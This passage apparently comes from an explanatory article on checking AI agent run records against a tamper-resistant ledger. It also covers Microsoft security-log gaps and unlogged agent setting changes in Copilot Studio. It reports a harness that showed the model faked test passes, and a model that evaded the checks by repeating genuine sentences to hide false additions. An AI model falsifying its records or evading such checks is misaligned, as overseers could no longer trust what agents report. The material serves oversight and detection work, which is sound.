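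In the strictest test, they fixed the comparison rules before making 84 runs with GPT-5.5. They then copied 66 of the records and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. The comparison detected 64 of the 66 alterations, including every addition. The check for invented or changed text flagged none of the 84 original records. The check for omissions correctly reported missing text in 15 of them, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

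Careful reading was much less effective. One model flagged 49 percent of 115 altered records from earlier runs, along with 5 percent of the originals. Another flagged 85 percent of the altered records, but also 42 percent of the originals. People reading in groups of three, with a majority vote deciding, flagged 37 percent of the altered records.

#### Conditions and limits

These results depend on a ledger that the harness can't edit or bypass. In the 84 runs, the harness could reach the network only through the logging proxy, and no attempt to connect another way succeeded. The operator also has to be honest, because it controls the ledger. The model provider's stored copies of model calls offer a partial check on the operator, and the copies of all 708 calls from these runs matched the ledger exactly.

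Recording only the messages to and from the model isn't enough. In another test, a modified harness changed failed test results to passes before the model saw them. The false results appeared in both the harness's record and the ledger's copy of the messages. The ledger also had each test process's exit code, which revealed the false passes in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For a refund, the equivalent evidence is the payment service's own entry, since a harness could also show the model a false confirmation.

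The ledger lacks the last tool output of a run because the harness never sends that output back to the model. It has only the exit code of the process that produced the output. The method also needs rules for each record format, and writing them can take trial and error. On an earlier set of 115 original records, the first version of the rules wrongly flagged 37. After Dai and colleagues added exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately write themselves, the revised rules flagged one.

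Someone who knows the rules may be able to get around them. A model with access to the rules hid 35 false additions by repeating genuine sentences from the same record. A stricter version of the check caught all 50 of the model's later attempts, but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from the coding agent Cline.

The experiments covered five harnesses and 14 coding tasks, with at most seven minutes per run. Only three of the harnesses were in the strictest test. The experiments tested false and altered records, not crashes. The same comparison could reveal records lost in a crash if the ledger is on a machine that the crash doesn't affect.

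### How long a gap can go unnoticed

Losses like these also happen in large commercial systems. In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of the security logs that its cloud customers use to investigate break-ins. According to the customer notice that Stewart quotes in *Microsoft tells customers it lost log data for key security products*, a bug in internal monitoring software disrupted log collection from 2 to 19 September. The services kept running, so no outage alerted customers to the loss.

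Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September, three days after it began, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. It told customers in October, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont still knew of two customers who had lost data and had not heard from Microsoft.

According to Microsoft's preliminary post-incident review, the monitoring software kept collecting events and saving them to a local disk, but the part that uploaded them got stuck. Restarting the software fixed the problem and uploaded whatever was still on the disk. If the disk had already filled up, the software had overwritten the oldest events, and nobody could recover them. For some services, the disruption lasted until 3 October.

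Heartbeats sent through the same upload path would have stopped along with the other records. An alarm within minutes might have let staff restart the software before local storage filled. Comparing totals could also have helped, because the missing logs caused Microsoft to undercharge for one service.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) describes a later and much longer gap, in which some sign-in events failed to reach one of Microsoft's security products from 17 February to 17 November 2025. Microsoft disclosed this on 16 March 2026. Only some events were missing, so a heartbeat could have kept arriving throughout. But the sign-in service still had all the events in its own log, so comparing daily counts from the two systems could have revealed the gap much sooner.

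That comparison fails if the source never records the event either. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports such a case in Microsoft's software for building AI agents. Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours for the log entries. Four kinds of change left no entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. These included removing an agent's login requirement and turning off its conversation log. An attacker with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users without leaving a record of the change.

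Microsoft fixed all four in October 2025, but by November two were again logging unreliably. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

Operators can run the same kind of test on their own agents. They can have an agent send a one-dollar refund to a test account once a day and after every software update, then check for the refund's intention record and result record. Each kind of action needs its own test, because a system that records refunds may still fail to record file deletions. A single test can easily miss an intermittent fault. If the log drops one entry in ten, a daily test has about a 52 percent chance of finding the fault within a week.
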